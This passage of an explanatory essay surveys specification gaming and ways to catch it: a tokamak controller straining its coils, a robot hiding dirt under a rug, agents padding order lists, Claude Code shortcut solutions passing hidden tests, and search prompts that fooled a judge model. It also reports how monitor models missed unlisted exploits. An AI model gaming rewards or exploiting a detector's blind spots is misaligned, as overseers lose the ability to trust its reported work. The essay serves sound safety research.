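Krakovna and colleagues give the best reason for comparing games and AI systems despite these differences. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A simulator bug made this possible, but they argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", which can also occur in the real world. The designers worked with a simplified picture of the world, and the agent exploited a place where that picture was wrong. The designers of a traffic system might similarly assume, wrongly, that the roads' control software has no security flaws.

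An experiment on a real tokamak supports this argument. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers trained a controller to keep the plasma stable. It succeeded, to the physicists' surprise, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. No human engineer would have used those coils that way. The physicists asked the researchers not to do it again, and the researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils.

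The researchers had given the controller access to the coils but no information about the strain, which was so obvious to the physicists that nobody mentioned it. No bug was involved. The designer of the invented corridor made the same kind of mistake.

The argument's weakness is that people can describe almost any surprise afterward as a false assumption. The argument explains why such different failures look alike, but doesn't predict the next one. To use it in advance, designers would have to write down specific assumptions, such as "every available coil is safe to use", and ask someone who knows the machine to check them.

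### The speedrun ruiner

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a 2024 forum post, proposes using games more directly, by building a tool that would watch the memory of any game, detect glitches and block them. The author argued that if the tool worked on games in general, similar methods would probably protect the rewards and simulators used to train AI, except when the AI is superintelligent.

A person would score the tool on each game, adding points for blocking important glitches and subtracting points for blocking unusually clever but fair play or for slowing the game down. The author gave a 25 percent chance that someone could build the general tool and a 50 percent chance that its methods would transfer well to AI training. If the second figure assumes that the tool exists, the chance of both is 12.5 percent. The author had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier and presented it as a low-effort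 addition to other safeguards.

One commenter thought the tool was practically impossible. The author suggested having it find where a game stores the character's position, score and inventory, and watch for sudden changes. That might catch Mario crossing to a parallel universe, but the tool would also have to allow for ordinary warp pipes, which move him suddenly by design. It would probably fail to detect the exploit in which a boat circled a lagoon for points, because the boat moved normally and hit real targets, so nothing in the game's memory would look odd.

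Another commenter raised a dilemma. If human feedback can teach a system to recognize something as vague as a glitch, developers can use that feedback to train the agent directly. If it can't, the detector won't work either. The author answered that the detector might still have different strengths and weaknesses from human feedback. That is reasonable, because two imperfect checks that fail in different cases can catch more glitches together than either can alone.

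An automated search can also find ways to fool the detector that checks its results. Dharna and colleagues describe an automated search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model judging whether each answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but also some that led the judge to label safe answers as unsafe, and these filled the collection with useless prompts. Comparing answers instead of scoring them one at a time made the judge harder to fool. If developers trained an agent to avoid triggering a glitch detector, the agent could likewise learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

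### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state a program reaches. In the invented corridor, one invariant could be that no character without a key is past square 5. A program that checked this after every move would stop the character who was knocked past the gate, even though the designer had never thought of that route. The check is practical because it requires only the current state, not a list of every state the game could reach.

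*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) used a rule of this kind for a simulated cleaning robot. The robot works in a room of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. When Osei rewarded the robot for raising that count, it learned to cover dirt and never put any in the bin.

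Osei then proved that, by the end of a run,

increase in the sensor's count = pieces put in the bin + pieces covered + pieces still being carried

This holds because every piece that disappears from the sensor's view must be in one of those three places. Suppose a program keeps the last two terms from ever totaling more than 1. If the sensor's count rises by 4, at least 3 pieces must be in the bin, whatever strategy the robot has learned.

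Osei's experiment used a penalty for covering or keeping dirt instead of a strict limit, so it did not test this guarantee. The retrained robot put two pieces in the bin and covered none. Osei writes that it no longer abandoned any dirt either, but the reported figures imply that it ended the run still carrying a third piece.

The equation depends on the room being simple. If the room had a door, the robot might push dirt outside, and the equation would no longer hold. Osei also chose the penalty with both of the robot's tricks in mind, tested only one arrangement of the dirt, and says that other environments may need a different argument.

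Invariants work best when designers can state exactly what must not happen, even if they can't imagine how it would happen. A rule that world numbers must be between 1 and 8 would have prevented the Minus World. Invariants help much less with vague goals, such as racing a boat well or writing a useful summary, because nobody has a formula for them.

### Testing on exploits left out of the catalog

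Developers can estimate how well a safeguard handles unexpected exploits by setting aside some known ones while they build it, then testing it on those. The test shows whether the safeguard works on exploits it wasn't designed around, though not what the next exploit will be.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) used a small task in which an agent had to check four orders against delivery records. The agent's score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The two listed exploits were removing unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without checking them. A third exploit, adding unnecessary orders and completing them, was not listed. An agent that completed two of the four required orders would score 50 percent, but if it also added and completed two extra orders, it would have completed four of six and would score 67 percent.

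A simple program with a rule for each listed exploit caught all 14 attempts to use them in 60 runs, with one false alarm, but caught none of the 25 examples of the unlisted exploit. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also caught none of those 25, even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. It usually identified the extra orders but classified the case as unfinished work. The same model had caught all ten prepared examples of the listed exploits, so testing it on those alone would not have revealed this failure.

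A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest runs, but all of its explanations wrongly claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list. When Kezendirane gave it more detailed evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. These results come from one artificial task and one prepared exploit, and Gemini used very little reasoning, so they may not apply to stronger monitors.

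In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with six public collections of gamed and honest responses. For each collection, they trained a small language model on the other five to detect gamed responses, then tested it on the one left out. The scores use the same measure as before, in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Collection left out | Before training | After training |
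|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien Realistic Reward Hacks | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski Reward-Hacking Prompts | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training improved results on five collections but made them considerably worse on the sixth. When Quan and colleagues instead tested a detector on new examples from collections it had trained on, it scored 0.997. They point out that this kind of test can overstate how well a detector would do on unfamiliar material, because the detector can rely on recurring formats and other peculiarities of a collection.

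Even a test that leaves out a whole collection may be too easy, because the other collections can contain the same kinds of exploit. A stricter test would leave out every example of one kind of exploit, as Kezendirane did.

Hidden tests can also share the weaknesses of visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three programming solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that relied on a shortcut and would not have worked in general. They passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases did not cover enough different situations.
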